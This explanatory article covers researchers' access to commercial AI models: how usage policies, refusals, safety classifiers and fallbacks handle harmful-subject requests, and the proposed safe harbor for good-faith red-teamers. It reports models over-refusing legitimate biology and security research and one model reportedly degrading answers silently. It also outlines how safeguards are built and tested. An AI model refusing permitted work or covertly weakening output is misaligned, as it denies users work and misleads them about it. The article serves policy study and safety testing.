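# Researchers' access to commercial AI models for harmful subjects and for other people's work

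## What researchers ask of commercial AI models, and what can stop a request

Scientists, security specialists and students now do part of their research with AI models owned by a few companies. A provider, a company that offers such a model to the public through an app or a programming interface (API), limits what people may do with it. The limits are tightest around harmful subjects, meaning topics whose content can hurt people or help someone hurt them, such as pathogens, hacking, hate speech, suicide and child abuse. Much legitimate research is about these subjects. Since June 2026 one provider, Anthropic, has also restricted some requests about building advanced AI.

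On July 1, 2026, the physician Derya Unutmaz posted a screenshot in which Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model on general release, appeared to refuse a request for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected his post and similar complaints. One user who asked about mitochondria did get a basic answer, with a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message, were "intentionally broad right now" and might catch safe, routine work.

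Screenshots on social media are weak evidence of how often this happened, but Anthropic's own figures are consistent with them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published that August, reported an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday health questions and school biology should now mostly go through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

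### Four kinds of request

Complaints about blocked research tend to run together four uses of a model that raise different worries and fall under different rules.

Some researchers need help studying harmful subjects. Much of this is dual-use research, whose methods or results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Whether a model will help depends largely on whether the researcher wants it to judge text or produce it. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 Stanford comparison of 30 developers' rules, observed that models will rate the toxicity of hateful content on request but will not write it. A researcher can therefore get help labeling real posts but may not get invented examples to train a detector. Broad bans also block work related to what they target. In its August 2025 *Usage policy update*, Anthropic acknowledged complaints that its blanket approach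 to political content had limited policy research and civic education, and it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters.

Other researchers want to test the model itself. Some try to jailbreak it, wording instructions so that it produces what its safeguards should prevent. This is usually called good-faith research when they do it to understand or reduce harm, stay within agreed limits, and report their findings responsibly. Many of these researchers want a safe harbor, which is a provider's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules. Safeguards also affect testers who aren't trying to bypass them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found before launch that Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index, mostly science questions, to an older model, and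 the firm published blended scores. Vals AI, another tester, issued two sets of scores, one that counted the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are for the launch version, before the August update.

Researchers also ask models to work on other people's papers by summarizing them, checking their statistics or rerunning their code. The large providers' usage policies don't ban this, but they do forbid passing work off as one's own. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* specifically prohibit using Co-Scientist, Google's research assistant, to plagiarize or to breach a journal's or institution's integrity rules. The difficulty comes from the content of the papers, since a paper about a toxin, for example, brings details of the toxin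 into the conversation.

The last use is the study or building of other AI systems, which ranges from debugging a small classifier to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Providers restrict researchers from using their models to build rival ones, and these restrictions have a history of dispute. Researchers can do some of this work on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. A license may still restrict how they use such a model, but no company can block their requests.

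A project can fall into more than one of these categories. A graduate student who reruns a published jailbreak on a new model is testing that model, repeating someone else's paper and handling harmful content at once, and a separate clause may cover each activity.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a virologist uploads a published paper to Fable 5 on how a strain of bird flu adapted to mammals, and asks whether the experimental controls support the paper's conclusion. Several layers of control apply to that request.

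**Terms of service.** These are the contract that a user accepts on signing up. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate the company's usage policy, so a breach of the policy is a breach of contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a similar agreement for individuals, and separate business terms cover a laboratory that connects its own software through the API. The company writes the terms before the virologist types anything, so nobody sees the question at this stage, and the user learns only what the document contains.

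A **usage policy** is the provider's list of what people may and may not use its models for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to modify, design or test biological agents to adjust their lethality, transmissibility or resistance to countermeasures. This clause doesn't cover judging the controls in a published experiment, but it would cover asking which mutation to try next to make the virus spread better, and it has no exception for virologists. The company again decides in advance and in general terms, without seeing the individual request.

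A **refusal**, in the strict sense, is the model itself declining a request, as its developer trained it to do. Klyman distinguishes the usage policy, which governs the user, from the "model behavior policy", which governs the model. Developers implement the model behavior policy partly by training on human feedback, which makes the model more likely to decline forbidden requests. No employee decides whether the virologist's question gets an answer. The outcome depends on the model's training and the text in front of it, and the user gets whatever explanation the model writes. Fable 5 would probably answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its test results and safeguards, reports very low refusal rates on harmless prompts in the areas of its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Anthropic measured these rates itself, and they reflect the model's behavior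 rather than the filters around it.

**Safety classifier.** A safety classifier is likely to stop the virologist's request. It is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can trigger a block. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how this works for cybersecurity on Claude Opus 5, a related model to Fable. A probe monitors the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request, and a second model, trained to judge the input and the output, checks whatever the probe flags. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier AI development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that they also check memory, connected services, web search results and files. The uploaded paper can therefore trigger a block even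 if the question is innocuous.

On that description, the virologist's university post counts only if the text mentions it, and anyone could have written that. The decision is automatic, at a threshold that Anthropic's staff chose knowing it would produce false positives, which are blocked requests that fall outside the intended restriction. Anthropic explains in its system card that it put broad coverage first in order to launch sooner and would work on precision afterwards. A blocked virology question is not always a false positive, because Anthropic means to keep a large share of dual-use biology away from Fable 5. The classifier may be working as designed when it blocks a legitimate question about bird flu.

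A fallback passes a blocked request to a less capable model than the one the user chose. According to section 1.5 of the system card, a request blocked in the web, desktop or mobile app goes automatically to a recent Claude Opus model, and a notice names that model, while a request blocked through the API stops there by default. The API response gives a reason for the refusal with a structured category. Developers can write their own retry logic or opt in to having Anthropic's servers pass the request on. A blocked API call still returns the status code 200, which ordinarily signals success, so a laboratory script that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal.

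According to Anthropic's help page, biology requests now go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the same check because the original message is still in the conversation. If the user turns off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a request is blocked, and the user can reword the request. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output appears, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point. The company justifies the difference by saying its false positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, but the help page gives no figures.

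So the virologist will most likely get an answer from Opus 5. That model has its own safeguards, but it does not pass biology questions on to another model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. The user knows about the switch, but Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at its release weakened its answers on frontier AI development without telling the user, and that Anthropic replaced this design with the visible fallback two days after launch.

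**Account review.** Repeated or serious flags can lead to action against the account, and people may review what the user did at this stage. Anthropic's Safeguards Team may warn a user or throttle, suspend or terminate access. Anthropic states in the same policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Google uses both automated systems and human review, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, and notifies the user in the product or by email once it confirms a violation. Users who repeatedly violate the policy can lose access to their wider Google account.

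**Appeal.** Users can contest a Google restriction through a link in the notice, and they can appeal to OpenAI if they think it enforced its policy by mistake. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't mention a way to appeal. Its help page offers a feedback button for a single wrong block. This feedback may improve the classifier later, but Anthropic doesn't promise the virologist a ruling on this paper.

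A request can thus comply with the contract and the policy, be acceptable to the model, and still be blocked. Conversely, someone who trains a model on a provider's harmless-looking outputs may pass every automatic check and still be in breach of contract.

### The wording on research in three policies

Klyman cites a 2023 count by Stanford researchers in which all 10 leading developers disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only 3 disclosed how they enforced those rules and only 2 gave users any justification when enforcing them. That count is now out of date, and so are some of the differences between companies that he recorded. For instance, he found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly prohibited content about eating disorders, but both now do.

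As of December 2026, the texts that matter most are the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has been in effect since November 20. The current version of Anthropic's policy dates to November 12, according to the outside tracker ConductAtlas (*Anthropic API Usage Policy*). Google last modified its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024.

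| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research in general | Allows research, evaluation and benchmarking within its limits on training other models; case-by-case exceptions for specific partners | No general exception; adjusted safeguards for approved users in some fields | "May make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or for substantial public benefit |
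| Weapons and pathogens | Bans weapons development, procurement or use | Adds detailed bans on altering or testing agents | No separate weapons clause; bans aid to terrorism and illegal activity |
| Computer security | Bans compromising another's system | Allows research on one's own systems, with the owner's authorization or within a bug bounty or disclosure program | Bans facilitating malware, phishing and disruption of services |
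| Testing safeguards | Bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumvention | Bans jailbreaking without prior authorization | Bans facilitating the circumvention of safety filters |
| Training on outputs | Bans it for models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's | Bans it for any AI model without prior authorization | No clause in this policy |
| Other people's work | Bans academic dishonesty and attempts to infringe intellectual property | Bans plagiarism and AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution | Bans violating intellectual property and deceptively presenting output as solely human work |

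OpenAI's policy is the hardest to apply. It allows model evaluation but bans "unsolicited" safety testing, without defining "unsolicited". A study of how often a model answers dangerous questions is a model evaluation, but it is also a safety test that nobody at OpenAI requested. The permission for evaluation appears under the heading on training and developing models, so it probably does not override the ban elsewhere in the list, but a cautious university lawyer could read it either way. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page also lists a separate policy that defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and another on research access.

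Anthropic is clearer about whom to ask, since jailbreaking and training on outputs both require its prior authorization. It is also the clearest of the three on security work, but it has no equivalent passage on which biology research is acceptable. Google's exception has the broadest wording but is the least definite in practice. The policy doesn't say how to obtain one, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* presented the new language as part of an update that changed neither the rules nor their enforcement. So either Google was already making such exceptions, or the clause gives researchers little they didn't already have.

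Under all three policies, the company decides whether to grant an exception. The main route is trusted access, a program that loosens some safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. A research credit program instead gives scientists free or cheap use of the standard model with every safeguard still in place, so it would not unblock the virologist's question. OpenAI also provides for private written terms that apply only to one partner and one use, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for government customers. Klyman warned in 2024 that because regulators and the public can see only the published policy, such negotiated contracts leave them with a misleading idea of who is using a model for what.

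## The case for letting researchers use models on harmful subjects

Many scientists and security specialists think that companies should let researchers use models to study dangerous subjects by default, instead of making them ask for an exception. They argue that nobody can reduce a harm without studying it, and that a model that won't discuss the harm hinders researchers more than it hinders people who mean to cause it.

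### The argument from defense

Security specialists made this case to the US government in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, a closely related version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In an open letter of June 15, security leaders including Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos argued that it is dangerous "to pull the best capabilities away from defenders without a good reason" while adversaries are advancing quickly. COR Summit (2026) counted over 300 signatories, though other outlets reported dozens. They asked the government to reverse the order, which would have restored Fable 5 with its safeguards in place, but their reasoning applies just as well to a provider's own blocks.

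The argument rests on four claims: defenders need the same knowledge as attackers, much of that knowledge is already public, researchers who are refused turn to other tools, and fields fall behind when models refuse to help with them.

The best evidence that defenders and attackers need the same knowledge comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused about one in eight. They refused most often when students wanted to harden a system or analyze malware, the tasks that bring defenders closest to attackers' methods. A student who asks how malware stays on a machine uses the same words as someone who wants to write it because, as Campbell and colleagues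 put it, "defenders must use offensive terminology to understand and counter attacks." The study tested models from 2024 and counted vague advice as refusal, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to current systems, but the overlap in vocabulary doesn't depend on that rate.

A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often repair it in the next release, but in biology, someone who learns what makes a virus spread more easily may need years to develop a vaccine, and an attacker could use the same knowledge in the meantime.

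Much of what Fable 5 blocked at launch was clearly public knowledge already, so blocking it had no obvious safety benefit. In *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze. "Za duże ryzyko"* (2026), the Polish site Spider's Web relayed tests by The Verge in which the model would not explain cell membranes, hay fever, asthma drugs or how mRNA vaccines work. The older Opus 4.8 answered many of the same questions. Fable 5 did, however, explain what TNT is and how armies have used chlorine as a weapon.

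Research data on viruses is a harder case, because public information can become more dangerous once someone trains a model on it. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whom Axios quoted in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), worries less about ChatGPT and Claude than about biological models that learn from DNA instead of text. Some developers deliberately left virology data out of the training, but as long as that data is on the web, other people can train the finished model further on it. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access to the data but objects to posting it anonymously.

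If a model can tell a toxicologist only what is already in the library, a refusal just delays the work. But the more the model adds to what the library has, the more it also gives attackers. A defender of access can reply that delays hurt a laboratory more, because it asks such questions every day while an attacker needs only a few answers. That may be right, but it depends on a guess about how attackers work.

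At least one detailed first-hand account supports the claim that refusals push work elsewhere. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher in Nigeria who works with phages, viruses that infect bacteria, describes answering a government call for vaccines against Lassa fever. The plan was to use the genetic sequences of Lassa strains circulating in Nigeria to pick out epitopes, the fragments of a virus that the immune system recognizes. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and withheld information. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, helped to design the epitopes. The researcher's laboratory is now ready to mount them on phages for testing, and the researcher questions what the safeguard achieved.

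The laboratory has yet to test the epitopes, so the account doesn't establish that DeepSeek's help was any good. Researchers who switch may not always end up with a worse tool, though. In an essay that the Berkman Klein Center summarized in *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), Schneier argued that other frontier models are probably a few months behind Fable at most, and open-source models less than a year. Axios, in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If so, the main loss when a blocked researcher switches may be that the provider can no longer see what the researcher is doing.

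The claim that blocked fields fall behind has the least evidence. Fable 5's restrictions date only from June 2026, and a few months is too short for a difference between fields to show. The Nigerian researcher's more modest point seems right. People who work on diseases endemic to poorer countries may be affected more, because safeguards cover the pathogens they have to study. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, gives a reason to expect harm in the long run. He writes in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that science depends on independent people checking each other's ideas, and that "you cannot have science advance only within a monolith."

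### What five fields need from a model

Researchers on **hate speech and extremism** mostly need models to label large collections of posts, for example by whether each post attacks a group or recruits for a movement. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems often disagreed about the same sentence. Researchers can only discover such disagreements if the models will process the material.

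Some of these researchers also need a model to write hateful text, because detectors learn from examples and real examples of insults without slurs are scarce. Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to produce the 274,000 toxic and harmless statements in *ToxiGen*. Detectors trained on these statements got better at recognizing hateful text written by people. The distinction Klyman noticed between rating hateful content and writing it could make it harder to repeat this work with a current commercial model.

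In research on **suicide and self-harm**, the posts and interviews are private and painful, so few researchers can share them. Common tasks include coding this material, which means marking each passage for signs such as a plan or a sense of being a burden, and writing artificial substitutes for it. In *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024) used several models, including ChatGPT, to write artificial posts that expressed suicidal thoughts. A detector trained only on these posts reached an F1 score of 0.82, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Adding 30% of a real dataset raised the score to 0.88. A model that answers every mention of suicide with a helpline number can't do either task, though that reply is sensible for a person in distress.

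Researchers who study **pathogens and toxins** need help with anything from textbook explanations to molecular design. The Lassa project fell in between, since it required choosing viral sequences and making a prediction about immunity. A toxicologist looking for an antidote needs to know how the poison binds to its target. Fable 5 still passes such requests to a weaker model. But when Anthropic announced the August update, it called biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and said it was working on a way to give biologists access to its best models.

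People who look for software vulnerabilities want a model to read code, find flaws and often show that a flaw is real by exploiting it. *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, in Scientific American, gives two examples. Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which the team fixed in Firefox 150. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tried the model on its own live code and found that it could chain several minor bugs into a serious one and write proof-of-concept code to test whether an attack would work.

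These are the best results in favor of permission, and they came from a class of model that Anthropic at first considered too dangerous for general release. The results support giving powerful models to known defenders, which is a narrower proposal than giving them to everyone. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6, a less capable model, helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs.

Researchers who study **deception by AI systems** need examples that they know for certain are lies. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) assembled 72,863 lies and honest answers for *Liars' Bench*, a set of test cases for lie detectors, and found that existing detection methods consistently missed some kinds of lie. They generated the answers with four open-weight models, so no provider could have blocked the work. A filter is unlikely to block a false statement about the capital of France, but a realistic test may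 set the lie in a story about sabotage, hacking or weapons, which a filter could block. Researchers who can't build such tests with the strongest commercial models will know less about how those models deceive.

### The complaints of June 2026

Biologists complained that month about what Fable 5 refused, while security researchers complained mainly that the government had taken it away.

The best-known complaint about science came from Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist before he left the company. "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," he wrote in a post that Goldman (2026) quoted in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. He described the model as "becoming a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project. The joke is about Fable 5's limits on AI development, though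 a reader could easily take it for a complaint about the biology filter. The complaint still matters to biologists, because many now build AI models to analyze their data and can meet both restrictions in one project. Neyshabur also argued that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows science and is "net negative for humanity," but he offered no measurement of the slowdown.

An anonymous biologist made the longest case against the biology filter in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog. The biologist mainly argues that since "all technology is dual-use," anyone who wants to restrict a tool should have to show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits, and that an imagined catastrophe isn't enough. The biologist recalls that the United States once listed cryptography as a munition, a control that few people now remember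 or miss.

In the post, the biologist also criticizes the evidence behind the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't publish the contents of its tests for biological risk, so the biologist examined a biology benchmark that outsiders can obtain, BioMysteryBench, and reported several errors. In one question that asked for a human organ, the genes came from a mouse. The biologist infers that the unpublished tests may be no better, but concedes that "for all I know, they could be perfectly fine." This is a fair reason to ask for outside review of the tests, but it is little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

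The post also weakens its own case. The biologist argues that slow experiments hold up drug development and that no amount of machine reasoning can replace them, yet ends by saying that these models could save millions of lives. If experiments are the bottleneck, blocking a question delays medicine less than the complaint suggests. The same bottleneck would hold back a weapon maker, which is what the biologist wants to show. The blog's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI developers, and the post draws on two of the company's essays.

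Even Andrej Karpathy, who had announced a month earlier that he was joining Anthropic, called the filters "a little too trigger-happy for launch," according to Goldman. A reader who works on AI models of genomes commented under Lambert's post that they wouldn't even try to talk to Fable.

The security researchers feared a lasting effect on what American companies would be willing to build. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," Stamos told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read the White House report on the jailbreak of Fable 5. In her account in The Atlantic, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the report described IT experts who asked the model to help find and patch bugs. She called this "the model working as intended" for defense. Anthropic had given her the report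 for her appraisal, but she said the company wasn't paying her.

Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations who teaches at Georgia Tech, argued in Scientific American that the damage would cross borders. He said banks and infrastructure companies should use the best AI to scan their own systems, and that foreign ones should too, because an attacker who gets into a European bank can move from there into American networks. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey called the order a "very blunt instrument" and expected it to drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Both were talking about a complete shutdown. A filter that stops only some requests does less of this damage, so their warnings apply less to Anthropic's safeguards than to the order, which the government lifted within three weeks.

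### The free-speech argument

The argument from defense only helps people who can show that they are defending something. The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, argues instead from the right to seek and share information, which doesn't depend on the asker's profession. The group's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) compared the policies of six chatbots with international human rights standards, which require a limit on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. It found the rules on hate speech and disinformation vague and broad. The chatbots also refused more than 40% of 140 test prompts on controversial subjects.

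The group's 2025 follow-up, *That Violates My Policies*, covered AI laws in six jurisdictions and models from eight companies. It reported that models had become more willing to engage with disputed topics, which is consistent with Anthropic's decision that August to narrow its ban on political content.

This argument is more useful than the one from defense to a historian of propaganda, or to a political scientist who wants the best statement of a view they reject. It has two limits. First, human rights law primarily binds governments, and a private company can claim some freedom to decide what its product will write. Second, the surveys dealt with opinions, and a person can defend the right to hear an offensive opinion without believing that anyone has a right to a protocol for culturing a pathogen.

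### Where the argument is weakest

Child abuse images are the clearest exception. Possessing them is a crime in the United States and many other countries, and US federal law does not generally exempt research. A scientist who copied the *ToxiGen* method and had a model generate examples to train a detector would therefore be committing a crime.

Researchers can study child abuse images without a model's help. Thiel (2023), at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched for them in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images and had child-protection organizations confirm suspected matches. He found more than 3,000 suspected cases without needing a model to produce or describe anything. Models can be more useful with text, such as for labeling chat logs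 in which adults groom children, because no images have to be shared. The law makes it harder to test whether an image generator can produce abuse material, and Britain has moved to exempt authorized testers.

The case is also weak for operational detail that a study doesn't need. A sociologist who codes extremist posts has no use for a working bomb design, even if some of the posts contain one. When The Verge asked about making anthrax, both Fable 5 and the more permissive Opus 4.8 blocked the question, and none of the biologists' complaints described above was about that. Some advocates of openness accept such limits. *Open platforms beat power plays*, an essay by a former member of Google Brain, Google's AI research team, attacks Anthropic for restricting work on rival models but calls the company's restrictions on hacking and bioweapons "well justified on safety grounds."

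A rule that researchers may have whatever their study requires would settle many cases in biology and the social sciences. The Lassa researcher, for example, needed epitopes but did not need advice on making the virus more transmissible. The rule would help much less in computer security, because the operational detail is often the result itself. Cloudflare learned which of its bugs were dangerous by having a model write code that exploited them, and the study could not have produced that finding without the exploits.

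## The case for protecting researchers who test the models themselves

People who test AI models prove that a safeguard is weak by getting past it, as specialists who exploit software flaws do, but most providers' terms forbid them to try. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., March 2024), 23 researchers from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere asked AI companies not to sue people who test released models in good faith, and not to close their accounts. Red teaming means playing the attacker to find a system's flaws. Some of the researchers announced an open letter with the same requests on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by six of the same researchers.

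The proposal concerns models that the public already uses. Companies test their models before release and invite some outsiders to help, but others have found many flaws after release. Outside researchers showed, for example, that safeguards could fail when a request came in a language with little training data. They also showed that customers could accidentally weaken a model's safety training by retraining it through the provider's own service. Longpre and colleagues argue that this work helps the companies, whose own safety teams may be too small and too uniform to anticipate the problems users around the world will run into.

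### What testers risk

When the paper appeared, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of this work. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke its terms, or take the researcher to court. Losing the account alone can be serious, because researchers need it for their other projects.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They kept most of the details private to protect the researchers. They describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He and the scientist Gary Marcus had reported that Midjourney, which makes images from text, had a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept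 the subscription fees. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

The authors report that fear of such treatment affects what researchers study and publish. Some choose milder subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. Others show their results only to close contacts because nobody has told them what they may release. These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, a sample the authors admit is imperfect. It leaves out everyone the rules deterred completely, so it may understate the problem. But the people in it also wanted the rules changed, and the paper says that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

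Seven months later Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, reviewed the same evidence in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) and found it thin. She listed published studies whose authors had attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble, and she pointed out that Southen had completed his project. The clearest loss she found was that one team had left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts to get past the safeguards led to suspension. So companies have punished some testers, but nobody has shown how much research this prevented.

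### Seven companies' policies in 2024

The paper compared what seven companies promised testers, and how openly they enforced their rules.

| Company | Safe harbor for testers | Explained its enforcement | Gave users a reason | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
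| Anthropic | Security research only, at the company's discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at the company's discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing if testers reported harmful outputs, but made no legal promise | No | No | No |

Most of the gaps come from the distinction between security and safety. Several companies would thank or even pay a researcher who reported a security flaw, such as a way into another customer's account, but a researcher who got the model to write hate speech had broken the usage policy. Even for security research, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher could not know beforehand whether the promise would apply.

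OpenAI added the words about model safety after its staff read an early draft of the paper, but the authors still found the scope unclear. Google has since filled two of its gaps by describing its enforcement and letting users contest restrictions.

### How the two safe harbors would work

Under the **legal safe harbor**, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, the rules for reporting a flaw. It would treat their tests as authorized under computer-crime law and would not claim that the tests bypassed copyright protections. It would also waive any terms that forbid the tests, but only for that research. If somebody else sued, the company would say that the researcher had acted in good faith.

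In return, researchers would have to test only the systems that the policy covers and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law.

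Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. The researcher could then defend the work in court on the basis of what they did. The company's promise would still cover only its own civil claims, since no company can protect a tester from prosecution.

The **technical safe harbor** would protect testers' accounts. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith testers, and would reinstate any it penalized by mistake. It also would not limit research because the results might hurt its business. Trusted access programs partly turn off a company's filters, but the draft commitment doesn't require this, so it would have done little for the biologists whose questions Fable 5 blocked in 2026. People testing the filters, though, can record each block as a result, and they need to keep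 their accounts after triggering a few hundred blocks.

The company still has to distinguish these accounts from an attacker's. Universities or nonprofits could help by vouching for researchers in advance. The company would give each partner organization its own API keys, and the partner would approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The authors suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing power and data with researchers, could help choose the partners. They cite a precedent in social media research, where the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data. They also recognize that a company could defeat the scheme by accepting only a few partners or excluding its critics.

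The other way is to review cases after an account runs into trouble. The paper's appendix sketches how this might go:

1. Before starting, the researcher registers their name, affiliation, API key, timetable and the forbidden topics they expect to touch.
2. When the company's monitoring flags an account, staff look for a registration. If they find none, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is a registration, they check that the institution is a recognized one, that the violations match the plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
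4. If they still have doubts, they can suspend the account, but they must give the researcher's supervisor a reason.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a set time such as 30 days.

The affiliation check excludes some of the people the proposal is meant to help. Southen was working as an independent artist, and it is unclear from the proposal which institution would have vouched for him. A nonprofit could vouch for people like him, but it would then be responsible for the conduct of people it doesn't know, and might reasonably turn some of them away.

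### Why the authors distrust company-run programs

Several of the seven companies already invited testers or gave some researchers extra access. The authors welcome these programs but think they cannot replace a general protection.

The companies select the participants, and many applicants never hear back. The authors describe "a strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its programs. They offer no acceptance figures, so this impression may be unfair to OpenAI, and they suggest that a backlog and too few staff are part of the reason applicants don't hear back. Free credits help researchers who would otherwise pay for each request, but the authors consider the funding too small for the number of people who could do useful tests.

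A company that chooses its own examiners can pick people who share its outlook, and an examiner who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. The paper quotes a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and a dozen other groups that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." A safe harbor would reduce researchers' dependence on the company but not end it, because the company would still own the model and could change or retire it during a study.

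The companies have seldom argued in public that outsiders shouldn't test their models. The paper's appendix quotes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection praising outside evaluation. OpenAI called it important for "the broader world" to be able to evaluate its research and products. The authors wrote to the address OpenAI gave for such questions to ask how that statement fitted with its usage policy, but nobody replied. Stanford HAI attributes the companies' reluctance to "fear of exposing flaws in their products," though this is a guess about motives. The companies' terms also deter attackers, as the authors acknowledge.

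### Could an attacker claim the same protection?

A person caught extracting instructions for a weapon can say that they were testing the safeguards. If the company has promised to leave testers alone, its staff may hesitate to act, which gives the attacker more time.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on conduct. An attacker who never reports the flaw, or who uses what the model produced, has broken the conditions and can be banned or sued like anyone else. They borrow this reasoning from the Knight Institute's earlier proposal to protect research on social media platforms. They add that attackers ignore the terms anyway, so a ban on testing mostly discourages honest people from looking for the weaknesses that attackers use.

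This answers the objection well for lawsuits. A court looks at what somebody has already done, and a promise not to sue honest testers gives a dishonest one no new ability. Protecting accounts is harder, because the company has to act while the requests are still coming in, before it can know whether a report will follow. If it leaves an impostor's account open for another week, a later suspension doesn't take back what the model wrote. Unlike contract terms, account bans also slow attackers down.

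Registration makes it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher, since they would need a recognized institution and a plan that matched their requests. It can't rule out a dishonest member of a real laboratory or a stolen key. How much this matters depends on the subject. A test that produces one more offensive joke does little harm if the tester turns out to be lying, but a successful test on pathogens might produce text that the company would not want even an honest tester to store. The paper allows for stricter rules on the most dangerous findings but doesn't specify them. It concedes that others may weigh the risks differently and that the trade-off "deserve[s] more empirical analysis."

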